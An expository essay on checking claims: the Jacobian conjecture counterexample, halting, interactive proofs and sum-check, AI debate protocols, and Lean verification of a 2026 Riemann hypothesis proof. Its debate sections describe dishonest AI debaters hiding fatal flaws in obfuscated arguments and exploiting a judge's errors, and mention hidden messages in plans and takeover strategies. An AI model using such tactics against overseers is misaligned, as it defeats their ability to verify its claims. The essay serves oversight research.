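At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2. That makes 1 + xy equal to −1/2, and 4 + 3xy also equal to −1/2, while y² is 9/4. The three coordinates are then:

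- First: (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- Second: −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- Third: 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

This point and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also map to (−1/4, 0, 0). The map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to several points.

To refute the conjecture, a map must merge points and have a constant non-zero determinant, so a checker has to confirm both. Merging points is common. Squaring, for example, sends both 1 and −1 to 1, but the conjecture doesn't apply to it because x² changes at a rate of 2x, which varies with x.

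To find the determinant, the verifier works out how fast each of the three outputs changes with each of the three inputs. This gives nine formulas, which go into a three-by-three grid. Where x and y are both zero, the grid is fairly simple:

| | Change with x | Change with y | Change with z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second output | 3z | 1 | 0 |
| Third output | 2 | 0 | 0 |

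The standard rule for a determinant gives 1 × (3z × 0 − 1 × 2) = −2 here, whatever z is. Elsewhere the nine formulas are longer, but when the verifier multiplies everything out, every term containing x, y or z cancels, leaving −2. The map therefore satisfies the conjecture's condition but not its conclusion.

A secondary-school pupil can do the fractions. The determinant takes either multivariable calculus and some linear algebra, which science students usually learn early in a degree, or a computer algebra program and the ability to type in the formulas correctly. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) used a proof assistant to confirm both parts in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The verifier also needs to know what the conjecture is to see why these two facts matter together, but doesn't need any algebraic geometry, the field it belongs to.

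Finding the map was harder than checking it. Tao notes that the determinant of a map like this could have had degree 18, so about 1,300 coefficients had to be zero. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, so the map's three polynomials have only 360 to adjust. He concluded that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to succeed. Other mathematicians soon found more natural ways to reach the map. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) builds essentially the same map from the polynomial x + x²y + x³z, but its author already knew that a counterexample existed.

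An outsider can check the map and be as sure as Tao that it works, while understanding far less about why. Tao wrote a long geometric account to make the cancellations look less miraculous, but admitted that he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for one of the steps.

### Wrong proofs of the same conjecture

For most of the conjecture's history, people tried to prove it rather than refute it. Kraus's own paper contained a flawed proof. The Monash Lens article *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* mentions later attempts by the famous mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, each found to contain a subtle error. Some wrong proofs appeared in journals, so both their authors and the referees had missed the errors.

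A proof of the conjecture has to cover every polynomial map with a constant determinant, and one unjustified step invalidates it. To find that step, a reader has to know which inferences about such maps are valid, and usually only specialists do. A pupil could have confirmed by hand that the map sends Alpöge's points to the same output, but would not have understood Gröbner's argument.

Because of the counterexample, anyone can now reject a purported proof for three or more variables without reading it, although doing so doesn't reveal where the mistake is. The two-variable case is still open, so specialists would need to read any new proof of it, unless the author wrote it in a form that a computer could check.

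### Claims about every case

To prove that a Sudoku has a solution, a producer can present the solution as a certificate, but proving that it has none means ruling out every way of filling the grid. Deciding whether a grid has no solution is a co-NP problem, and nobody knows a general kind of short certificate for it. A producer could list every attempt and show where each one fails, but on large grids the list would be far too long to read. Most complexity theorists believe that NP and co-NP differ, which would mean that no format for short certificates could work in general, but they haven't proved it.

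Some claims about every case have short certificates. Calling a number prime means that no smaller number except 1 divides it, and Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a certificate much shorter than a list of failed divisions. But somebody has to discover how to certify each type of claim, which can be a research achievement in itself.

Chess is harder still. Suppose a grandmaster announces that a certain move wins. The claim is that after every reply there is a good move, and after every reply to that there is another, and so on to checkmate. If the opponent always has 30 legal replies and the win takes ten moves, a complete demonstration covers 30¹⁰ lines of play, or about 590 trillion. For chess generalised to boards of any size, theorists have proved that no polynomial-time algorithm picks out the winning positions, and they know no short certificates either. A spectator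 who watches the grandmaster win has seen one line. (In some problems of this kind, a verifier who can question the producer does much better than one who only reads a certificate.)

Forum commenters have compared the checks that worry AI safety researchers to these problems. One suggested that confirming a plan contains no hidden message is like a co-NP problem, since seeing the plan doesn't make it easy to verify that there is no message. Deciding whether some actions are the first half of a strategy for taking over the world might be closer to judging a chess position. These are analogies, because nobody has stated either task precisely enough to classify it.

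### Programs that halt

For some claims about computer programs, the difficulty goes beyond the length of the certificate. A program *halts* if it eventually stops running. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a program D that reads the text of any program and determines whether that program would halt if given its own text. D then does the opposite, running forever if the answer is yes and halting if the answer is no. Given its own text, D would halt if and only if it didn't halt, so the algorithm can't exist.

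Rice's theorem, which Leike cites when he discusses unsafe code, extends this result to any property of a program's output that holds for some programs and not others. For example, the flaw might be printing the user's password. Given any program, a programmer can suppress its output and add a last line that prints the password. The new program has the flaw exactly when the original halts, so a perfect flaw detector would also decide halting, which is impossible.

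To show that a program halts, the producer can state the number of steps, and the verifier can run the program for that long, though this might take a very long time. To show that a program has a flaw, the producer can supply an input that triggers it. But no sound system of certificates can cover every program that runs forever, even if the certificates can be any length. If one did, a computer could search for both kinds of certificate at once and determine whether any program halts, which is known to be impossible. Since flawlessness can depend on running forever, no sound system of certificates can cover every flawless program either.

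### Wentworth's example and the replies

Wentworth used the halting problem to argue that producing something can be easier than checking it. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a single word and stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it halts.

Several commenters replied that a real verifier has an easier job. One compared it to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments and perhaps a more exact definition of "tall", but the customer can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, a verifier who asked for a halting program and received one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic could send it back, because nobody needed such an awkward program.

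Other commenters pointed out that the verifier has to judge only one program, while Turing's theorem is about a method that works for all programs. The verifier could accept only programs without loops or recursive calls, which always halt. This rule is sound and takes little skill to follow, but it is incomplete and rejects most useful software. The verifier can extend it to allow loops that repeat a fixed number of times, and can ask the producer to prove that any other kind of loop ends.

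Wentworth answered that an adversarial producer would look for a program that fooled the verifier, not one that left the verifier unsure. He added that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers needn't catch every problem, and that if missing an error meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The commenter who mentioned sand replied that under that rule nobody would be competent to write papers either. The commenter also said that a security flaw may be very hard to find, but people can usually confirm it once someone points it out. To the commenter, this seemed true even of entries in a contest for writing innocent-looking malicious code, and AI systems could point out the flaws.

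Wentworth doubted that a lack of known exceptions showed much, because people wouldn't notice a flaw they couldn't recognise. The commenter replied that people could find such flaws by running the software and letting someone attack it. Another participant's objection to relying on such tests seems stronger to me.

 Confirming that each reported flaw is real doesn't show that no flaws are left, and a user needs to know the latter.

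The advice to reject anything unclear works best when clarity can be tested mechanically, as in the rule about loops. A verifier who relies on a feeling of clarity can still be wrong about whether the work is clear. For the advice to work, the verifier must also be able to understand some version of the work. The director who can't read Japanese could send the contract back a hundred times and never receive a Japanese text they could understand.

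Sometimes the verifier can't refuse a candidate that is hard to check. A doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient based on the tumour that is there, however hard it is to classify. In such cases nobody designed the object to be checked, and declining to decide also has consequences. A website, by contrast, can refuse raw code from its users and accept only simple formatting, which is much easier to make safe.

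### Making and recognising a hash

Part of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "producing". In the P versus NP question, the producer receives a puzzle and has to find its solution. In Wentworth's example, the producer makes any object that fits a description, and the verifier receives an object that somebody else chose. Making an object that fits a description can be easy even when solving a given puzzle is very hard.

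Hash functions are one of Leike's exceptions to his rule, because producing a hash can be much easier than checking where it came from. Suppose someone picks a prime number below 10⁴⁰ and hashes it, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. A stranger who sees only the resulting string and wants to know whether it came from such a prime has no known method much better than hashing the candidates one by one. There are about 10³⁸ of them, so a machine that tried 10¹⁸ every second would need around three trillion years to try them all.

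The prime itself is a certificate, like the original picture in Leike's example. So the question is an ordinary NP problem and is hard only for someone without the certificate.

Hash functions are assumed to be hard to reverse, but nobody has proved that any of them is. Such a proof, in the sense of "hard" that theorists use, would also prove that P ≠ NP. Cryptographers trust particular designs because years of attacks have failed, and AI systems have begun to find attacks that people missed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a serious weakness in a digital signature scheme called HAWK and a better attack on a shortened version of AES. HAWK and AES are not hash functions, and neither attack affected any system in use.

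## How a weak verifier can question a stronger prover

Some claims, such as that a large Sudoku has no solution, have no known short certificate for a verifier to read. In the 1980s, complexity theorists discovered that a verifier can still check many of these claims by questioning the producer, whom they call the *prover*, as long as the prover can't predict the questions.

In an *interactive proof*, the verifier can toss coins but has only polynomial time. The prover has unlimited computing power and may be lying. They exchange messages about a claim, and the verifier accepts or rejects it. Completeness means that an honest prover can persuade the verifier of a true claim with probability at least 2/3. Soundness means that no prover can persuade the verifier of a false claim with probability above 1/3. These thresholds are a convention, because the verifier can make errors as rare as anyone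 wants by repeating the conversation and taking the majority result.

Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found an early example in 1987. Suppose a prover claims that two railway maps, each with a thousand unnamed stations, show different networks. If the networks were the same, a list matching each station on one map to a station on the other would be a certificate. Nobody at the time knew a short certificate that two networks differ. But the verifier can secretly choose a map by tossing a coin, redraw it with the stations in scrambled positions, and ask the prover which map it came from. If the networks differ, a prover with enough computing power can always tell. If they are the same, the redrawn map could equally have come from either, so the prover can only guess. If the verifier repeats the test twenty times, a lying prover has about one chance in a million of guessing right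 every time.

This verifier can't compare the maps without help, but only has to scramble one and remember the coin toss. A more intelligent liar would do no better, because intelligence doesn't help in guessing how the hidden coin landed.

### What Shamir's theorem adds to NP

For several years nobody knew how much a verifier gains by asking questions. According to *Lecture Notes 22*, a handout on complexity theory, two negative results in 1987, one of them by Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser, suggested that interactive proofs might not be much more powerful than certificates. On 13 December 1989, Fortnow, Carsten Lund, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan had an interactive proof for counting problems, such as how many solutions a puzzle has. Adi Shamir had a far more general result thirteen days later.

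Shamir (1992) proved in *IP = PSPACE* that interactive proofs can verify exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and all of co-NP, so a verifier can check either that a Sudoku has a solution or that it has none. It also includes determining who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns. Most theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though they haven't proved it.

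The verifier needs both to ask questions and to flip coins. Without the coin flips, the prover could predict every question and write out the whole conversation in advance. That transcript would be an ordinary certificate, so the verifier could verify only answers to problems in NP.

### The sum-check protocol

The 1989 results depend on a procedure called *sum-check*, which lets a verifier confirm a huge sum without adding up its terms. It is still used, and Thaler (2025) argues in *Sum-check Is All You Need* that the fastest systems for proving that a computer ran a program correctly get their speed from it.

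Take the formula g(x, y) = x + y + xy, and do all arithmetic modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. The prover claims that the values of g add up to 5 when x and y each range over 0 and 1. This is true, since g(0,0) = 0, g(0,1) = 1, g(1,0) = 1 and g(1,1) = 3. The protocol deals with one variable at a time:

1. The prover adds up over y only, leaves x as an unknown X, and sends the result, 3X + 1.
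2. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 1 and 4, and confirms that they add up to 5.
3. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 4, and sends it to the prover. Since 3 × 4 + 1 = 13, the prover must now show that g(4,0) + g(4,1) = 13.
4. The prover sends 5Y + 4 as the formula for g(4, Y).
5. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 again, gets 4 and 9, and confirms that they add up to 13.
6. The verifier picks another random number, say 7. The prover's formula gives 5 × 7 + 4 = 39.
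7. The verifier computes g(4,7) = 4 + 7 + 28 = 39 without help, and accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 6. The verifier would immediately reject 3X + 1, because its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 4, which don't add up to 6. The prover has to send a different line, such as 4X + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 5. Two different lines meet at most once, and these two meet at X = 0. If the verifier picks 0, the prover only has to defend a true claim from then on, and the verifier will accept the false sum. The chance of this is 1 in 101.

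If the verifier picks 4 instead, the prover's line gives 17, but the true value is 13. The prover must now defend 17, and could send 9Y + 4, whose values at Y = 0 and Y = 1 are 4 and 13, which add up to 17. This line meets the true one, 5Y + 4, only at Y = 0. If the verifier then picks 7, the prover's line gives 67, but the verifier computes 39 and catches the lie. A lying prover escapes only if, in one of the two rounds, the verifier happens to pick a point where the false and true lines meet. The probability of this is at most 2/101, or about 2%.

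In general, a lying prover's chance of escaping detection is at most the sum of each variable's highest power, divided by the modulus (Katz, *ZK Proofs*). With a prime modulus near 2⁶¹, the same liar would escape less than once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

The verifier's picks have to be unpredictable. A prover who knew that the first pick would be 4 could send 75X + 16. Its values at 0 and 1 are 16 and 91, which add up to 107, or 6 modulo 101. Its value at 4 is 316, or 13 modulo 101, which matches the true value, so the prover could answer honestly from then on. A translator who knows which ten clauses the reviser will read has the same advantage.

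Checking a sum of four terms this way saves no work. With 50 variables, the sum has over a quadrillion terms, but the verifier only has to go through 50 short rounds and compute one value of g, while the prover does the quadrillion additions. To apply this to a Sudoku, someone writes the rules as a formula that equals 1 for each correct way to fill the grid and 0 for every other way. The sum then counts the solutions, and the prover claims that it equals 0. The verifier needs only some school algebra and a computer.

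### When the formula is a person's judgement

In the last step, the verifier computed g(4,7), although only 0 and 1 meant anything in the original question. This was possible because g is an explicit formula. Suppose the claim depends instead on whether a lawyer would approve each clause of a contract. A computer can store any clause as a string of 0s and 1s, and the lawyer can judge the clause. But if the protocol puts a 4 in the string, the string no longer represents a clause that the lawyer can judge.

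Theorists represent such a judge as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that Shamir's theorem doesn't hold for computations that consult an arbitrary oracle, and cites a proof that no method of questioning a single prover can work for all such computations. (Fortnow and Sipser's negative result was also about computations with an oracle, and the 1989 proofs got round it by using the formula itself.) If the result depends on all of the oracle's answers being right, the verifier has to check every answer, so the prover's help saves it no work.

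### Two provers who disagree

A second prover removes this difficulty. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems on a game in which two of them answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which one gave the most true, useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

One of their examples is a dispute about how many prime numbers there are below some limit. Suppose Alice says there are 26 below 100, when there are 25. Bob disagrees, so Alice has to say how many are in each half of the range. She says 15 below 50, which is right, and 11 from there up, which is one too many. If she had given two correct numbers, the judge would have seen that they didn't add up to 26. Bob challenges the upper half, Alice splits that, and they continue:

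| Range in dispute | Primes in it | Alice's number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 99 | 25 | 26 |
| 50 to 99 | 10 | 11 |
| 75 to 99 | 4 | 5 |
| 88 to 99 | 2 | 3 |
| 88 to 93 | 1 | 2 |
| 91 to 93 | 0 | 1 |
| 91 | 0 | 1 |

The judge now has to decide only whether 91 is prime. It isn't, because 7 × 13 = 91. The judge has done a few additions and checked one number. If the range went up to 10¹⁸, the judge would need only about sixty rounds.

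The general result uses the same idea. If Alice makes one statement and the judge checks it, they can settle the questions in NP. If Bob may reply, Alice wins only if she has a statement that survives every possible reply. Writing H for the judge's procedure, q for the question, and x and y for the two statements, she needs

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means "there is an x such that, for every y, the judge says yes". Each further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for every". If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, then debate with perfect play covers all of PSPACE. That is as much as Shamir's verifier can check, and here the judge's procedure can include black-box human judgement.

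To play perfectly, Bob had to know the correct count for each half of the range. If he had challenged the lower half in the first round, where Alice was telling the truth, he would have lost. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite for finding these counts takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps for numbers with 200 binary digits, but the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. The proposal also depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that only evidence can settle whether this holds in a particular setting. Chen and colleagues doubt that it is safe to assume that two AI systems will have equal abilities, that both will really try to win, and that one of them will be telling the truth.

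### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people about physics questions. Barnes and Christiano had revised the rules several times to stop dishonest debaters from being evasive or ambiguous, but they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*.

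One example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody knew those primes when the example was written. Some tests can quickly show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. Bob has run one, so he knows that RSA-2048 has factors other than 1 and itself. Alice claims that it has none, and divides this into the claims that there is no such factor below some number X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these is false. If he could always tell which, he could keep halving the range until he had factored the number. If he guessed instead, he would have to be right about a thousand times in a row.

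A judge would probably see through this case, since Bob can point out that confirming his test is much easier than factoring. Barnes and Christiano found no such giveaway in the physics debates. A dishonest debater starts from a false answer and picks a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater then defends that claim by picking another in the same way, and repeats this many times. If any of these claims is true, the debater can safely defend it, and if all of them are false, the debater has many false assumptions to argue from.

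An honest debater with a long and correct argument can look just as bad. The dishonest opponent says there must be an error somewhere but can't say where, which is also what an honest critic of an obfuscated argument would say. Checking a few steps at random doesn't help much, because nearly all the steps in an obfuscated argument are correct too.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws, or so robust that overturning it would take many flaws. In complexity terms, limiting the debaters to polynomial time reduces the class of problems the verifier can judge from PSPACE to MA, in which the verifier reads a certificate and may toss coins. Many theorists suspect that MA is the same as NP, so this limit may remove most of what questioning added.

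They think this matters for human expertise too. Experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more claims than they could prove to that standard in steps a layperson can verify. Experts rely on concepts and intuitions from experience, and an argument that does without these can become so long that even the expert can't find its errors.

### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by having Alice write out her whole argument, including every point that calls for human judgement. Bob reads it and names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the conclusion is false, one of the written steps must be wrong, and Bob can find it by checking them in order. The honest debater therefore needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the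 simplest version, the number of human judgements does not depend on the length of the argument.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little the judge has to read. Suppose a computation has about a million elementary yes-or-no operations, and Alice writes down the result of each one. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which operation Bob disputes and three more to check it.

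Real judges disagree, so the 2023 paper also has a version for uncertain opinions. In its example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She excludes one study and estimates a 3/4 probability that a human rater would see a clear methodological flaw in it. If Bob objects, a sample of raters looks at the study, and Alice wins if roughly three quarters of them see the flaw. The number of ratings needed grows with the square of a measure of how sensitive the final answer is to small shifts in such opinions, so the method is practical only if those shifts barely affect the answer.

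The 2023 protocol's main assumption is that Alice can produce a complete argument that people could check in full, given enough time. An AI system's own reasoning might be short, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version people can judge may be far too long for the system to write. This is the reason to have debaters split up an argument as they go, as Alice and Bob did with the primes, but splitting allows obfuscation. The protocol is therefore of little use to an expert who knows the answer but can't spell out why.

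### Making the critic estimate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the splitting but changes Bob's job. Alice divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice must then choose a subclaim where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues from that subclaim, and a human judges the last round.

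Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, knowing that one is false but not which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is most likely true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw again among ten further subclaims, he will be off by about one percentage point. Alice's reward depends on the size of Bob's error, so she gains very little from a flaw she can't find herself, and Bob no longer has to find it either. If Alice is honest and Bob's estimates are badly wrong, she can trace the error through further subclaims to a question on which the human judge will side with her.

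This works only for *stable* arguments. Suppose each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the overall conclusion then changes with probability at most ρ × ε. If Alice concludes that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do, ρ is 4. If her conclusion requires all of a hundred subclaims to be true, ρ is 100. Bob can defeat an honest but unstable argument by expressing slight doubt about every part, so the protocol gives up some completeness to stay sound. Most mathematical proofs are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give computer-checked proofs of their mathematical subclaims and debate the rest.

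Other limits matter more to anyone relying on the result. Soundness holds on average over many questions, not for each one. Bob's effort also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so Alice can offer only a few at a time. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but its method for constructing him needs access to the correct answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds him. The first version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which made its main theorem incorrect, but three of its authors later found and fixed the error.

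### Limits on fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a protocol that removes some of these restrictions. Alice again splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick a subclaim at random to examine.

Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers in a field support an assumption, and she names 66 that do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob has a better than one in four chance of finding one of these with a single random pick, and about a 94% chance with ten. But if Alice names only 50 papers, being wrong about one could overturn the majority. Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so the rules don't let her argue that way.

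If each paper needs a further debate of the same kind, and the argument has three levels, the chance of catching a lie in one run is at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. About 300 runs would catch it with 99% probability, whereas examining every branch would take almost a million judgements. Bob only has to understand the argument's structure well enough to sample from it, even if he doesn't know which subclaim is false. The guarantee covers every individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does.

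Li and colleagues also proved that their protocol is close to the best possible. If people can only ask for human judgements and can't see inside the process that produces them, no other protocol can check such an argument with many fewer judgements. Under that restriction, checking a fragile argument therefore takes many judgements whichever protocol is used.

The single-prover protocols of Chen, Kalai and Xi rely on a similar condition. They work without a second debater in two cases. In the first, the conclusion would still hold if a small share of the oracle's answers were wrong, so the verifier can check a sample. In the second, the oracle has enough algebraic structure for inputs like the 4 in sum-check to be meaningful. Databases can have this structure, but nobody has shown that human judgement does. A person often has only one AI system to question. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive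 Proof* (2026) addresses that case with a protocol in which the person accepts a claim only after it passes checks that each have a limited chance of letting a false claim through.

### The claim and the last step

All these protocols start from a claim that is definitely true or false, such as "there are 25 primes below 100", and an agreed way of breaking it down. "This is a good translation" doesn't qualify until the parties agree on what would count against it. If they agree on the wrong standard, the verifier may correctly accept that the translation meets it without learning whether the translation is good.

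They also end with a step that the verifier has to judge correctly. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one AI system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says a function returns the wrong value, and the dispute narrows to how a software library behaves and then to which version of the library is installed. Almost anyone with access to the computer can look that up. In the caffeine example, the last step is deciding whether a study has a clear methodological flaw, and someone who has never learned how trials work can't do that reliably.

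Even if the judge rarely makes mistakes at this stage, a dishonest Bob can exploit them. Suppose an argument has 10,000 correct steps and the judge would wrongly reject 1% of them. If Bob knows the judge well, he can choose from those 100 steps, and he needs to challenge only one to get the argument rejected. The basic theorems rule this out by assuming that the judge answers the last question correctly.

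Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, studied AI systems that learn from such verdicts. For any number d above 1, they found problems that a learner could master with at most d mistakes if the judge were always right. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, the learner makes at least a fixed fraction of d × k mistakes, so one wrong verdict can cause many wrong answers. They also point out that the learner may never find a winning strategy for the honest side, even if one exists.

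A debate between two AI translators could narrow what the director with the Japanese contract has to check from a hundred clauses to one phrase in clause 14. One translator says the phrase preserves the exception in the English text, and the other says it doesn't. The director would still need a dictionary that settles the point, or someone who reads Japanese.

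## Machine-checked proofs that nobody fully understands

A debate between AI systems ends with a question that somebody has to judge correctly. In mathematics, people can instead write an argument in steps so small that none needs judgement, and have a program called a *proof assistant* check them. An outsider with a big enough computer can then confirm a proof that no mathematician fully understands. Dozens of people did this in November 2026, after a mathematician released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with an AI system. But somebody still has to know that the formal version states the right theorem.

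### How a proof assistant works

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, by the mathematician Thomas Hales (2026), describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. This takes far too many steps to do by hand, so mathematicians use proof assistants. The most popular is Lean, which the computer scientist Leo de Moura introduced in 2013.

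A Lean user first writes a formal statement, which is code that defines the claim. The user then writes a proof, which derives the claim from definitions, earlier theorems and axioms (assumptions accepted without proof). Lean proofs normally rely on at most three axioms, one of which treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The *proof kernel*, a small program inside the proof assistant, then checks every step against fixed logical rules.

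Each step is very simple. Lean builds the whole numbers by starting at 0 and repeatedly taking the next number. It defines addition by two rules: a + 0 is a, and a plus the number after b is the number after a + b. To check that 2 + 2 = 4, the kernel confirms the following:

1. 2 + 2 is the number after 2 + 1, by the second rule.
2. 2 + 1 is the number after 2 + 0, by the second rule again.
3. 2 + 0 is 2, by the first rule.
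4. So 2 + 2 is the number two places after 2, which is 4.

Users usually build on Mathlib, a shared library, instead of starting from scratch. By Hales's count, more than 700 people have contributed over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems to it.

Readers of an ordinary proof have to trust the author to some extent, because authors leave out steps they consider obvious. Lean's kernel accepts no gaps. A user who can't fill one may write "sorry" in its place, but Lean then lists the gap as an extra assumption, so it doesn't matter whether the author is careful, honest or human. A formal proof is a kind of certificate, though it can be an enormous one, and its soundness depends on the kernel.

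### From Kepler's spheres to Fermat's theorem

Mathematicians began to want machine-checked proofs when some proofs grew too long for referees to check. In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of a space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees, who reported after about four years that they were 99% certain it was correct, but that they couldn't certify all the calculations and had run out of energy. Because the referees were Hales's peers, they probably lacked time more than skill.

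Hales then started Flyspeck, a project to write the whole proof formally. It finished in 2014, after about 20 work-years, and the result was about 500,000 lines long.

A machine check can also help an author who isn't sure of a proof. In December 2020 Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, asked Lean users to check a theorem that he thought might be his most important. He was not entirely sure of the proof, and it was hard to find anyone better qualified to referee it (Quanta Magazine, 2021). The Lean users confirmed the proof.

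AI has since removed most of the labour. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in the 1990s. Hales reports that AI wrote the formal proof's 13 million lines in 11 days.

### Seventeen million lines

In those cases, mathematicians already had a proof in prose, but they had none for the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function (the complex numbers at which it equals 0), apart from some well-understood ones, have real part 1/2. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

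On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who had refuted the Jacobian conjecture that summer, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that it consisted of 175,187 files of Lean code, with about 17 million lines, 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no explanatory comments. Alpöge had a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which he chose not to publish. He admitted that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument, and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

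Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had explained how to treat such a release. His post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena, lists four questions to ask about Lean code, especially if an AI system wrote it. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process it all without errors? Does it prove the formal statement, and not a similar one? And does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

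Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, published the results of his checks at MIT on the day of the release. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a separate set at the University of Waterloo. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement of 21 November, reports further checks by volunteers. Together they tested for these faults:

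| Possible fault | Check | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the proof is missing or broken | Compile every file | Sutherland, Rubinstein and dozens of volunteers |
| The proof uses an extra assumption | List the axioms behind each main theorem | Sutherland and Rubinstein |
| Someone has altered the library's definitions | Compare the Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte | Sutherland |
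| The final theorem is not the Riemann hypothesis | Compare it with a separate file that contains only the statement | Volunteers and Sutherland, using two different tools |
| A bug lets a false step through | Run the proof through several independently written kernels | Sutherland, Rubinstein and volunteers |

None of the checks found a fault, but a few programs failed to produce a result. These were failures of completeness, not soundness. Older versions of two kernels couldn't handle one construction in the proof, and another kernel reached its step limit on five files but accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit.

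The joint statement expresses "full confidence" in the proof. It lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the complete exported proof, but Maier reports that this check was still running the next morning. The kernel had by then accepted every file separately, so the full run mattered little. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted it.

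Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports reactions from outside the Lean community. The *Guardian* wrote that experts had found that the claim checked out, and in *Scientific American* Sutherland called it a historic moment. Maier quotes Sutherland as saying the chance that anything was "fishy" was approximately zero.

Sutherland is a number theorist, but he didn't use number theory to run these programs. He published instructions for repeating the fastest check, which requires a computer with about 50 gigabytes of memory and a few typed commands. The check finished in under four minutes on a machine with 64 processor threads.

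A second claimed proof, posted the same day, shows how checking differs when a proof is written in prose. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI, claiming to prove a generalised version of the Riemann Hypothesis. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. An expert has to go back to the text and follow the argument to confirm such a problem.

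### Bugs in the checker

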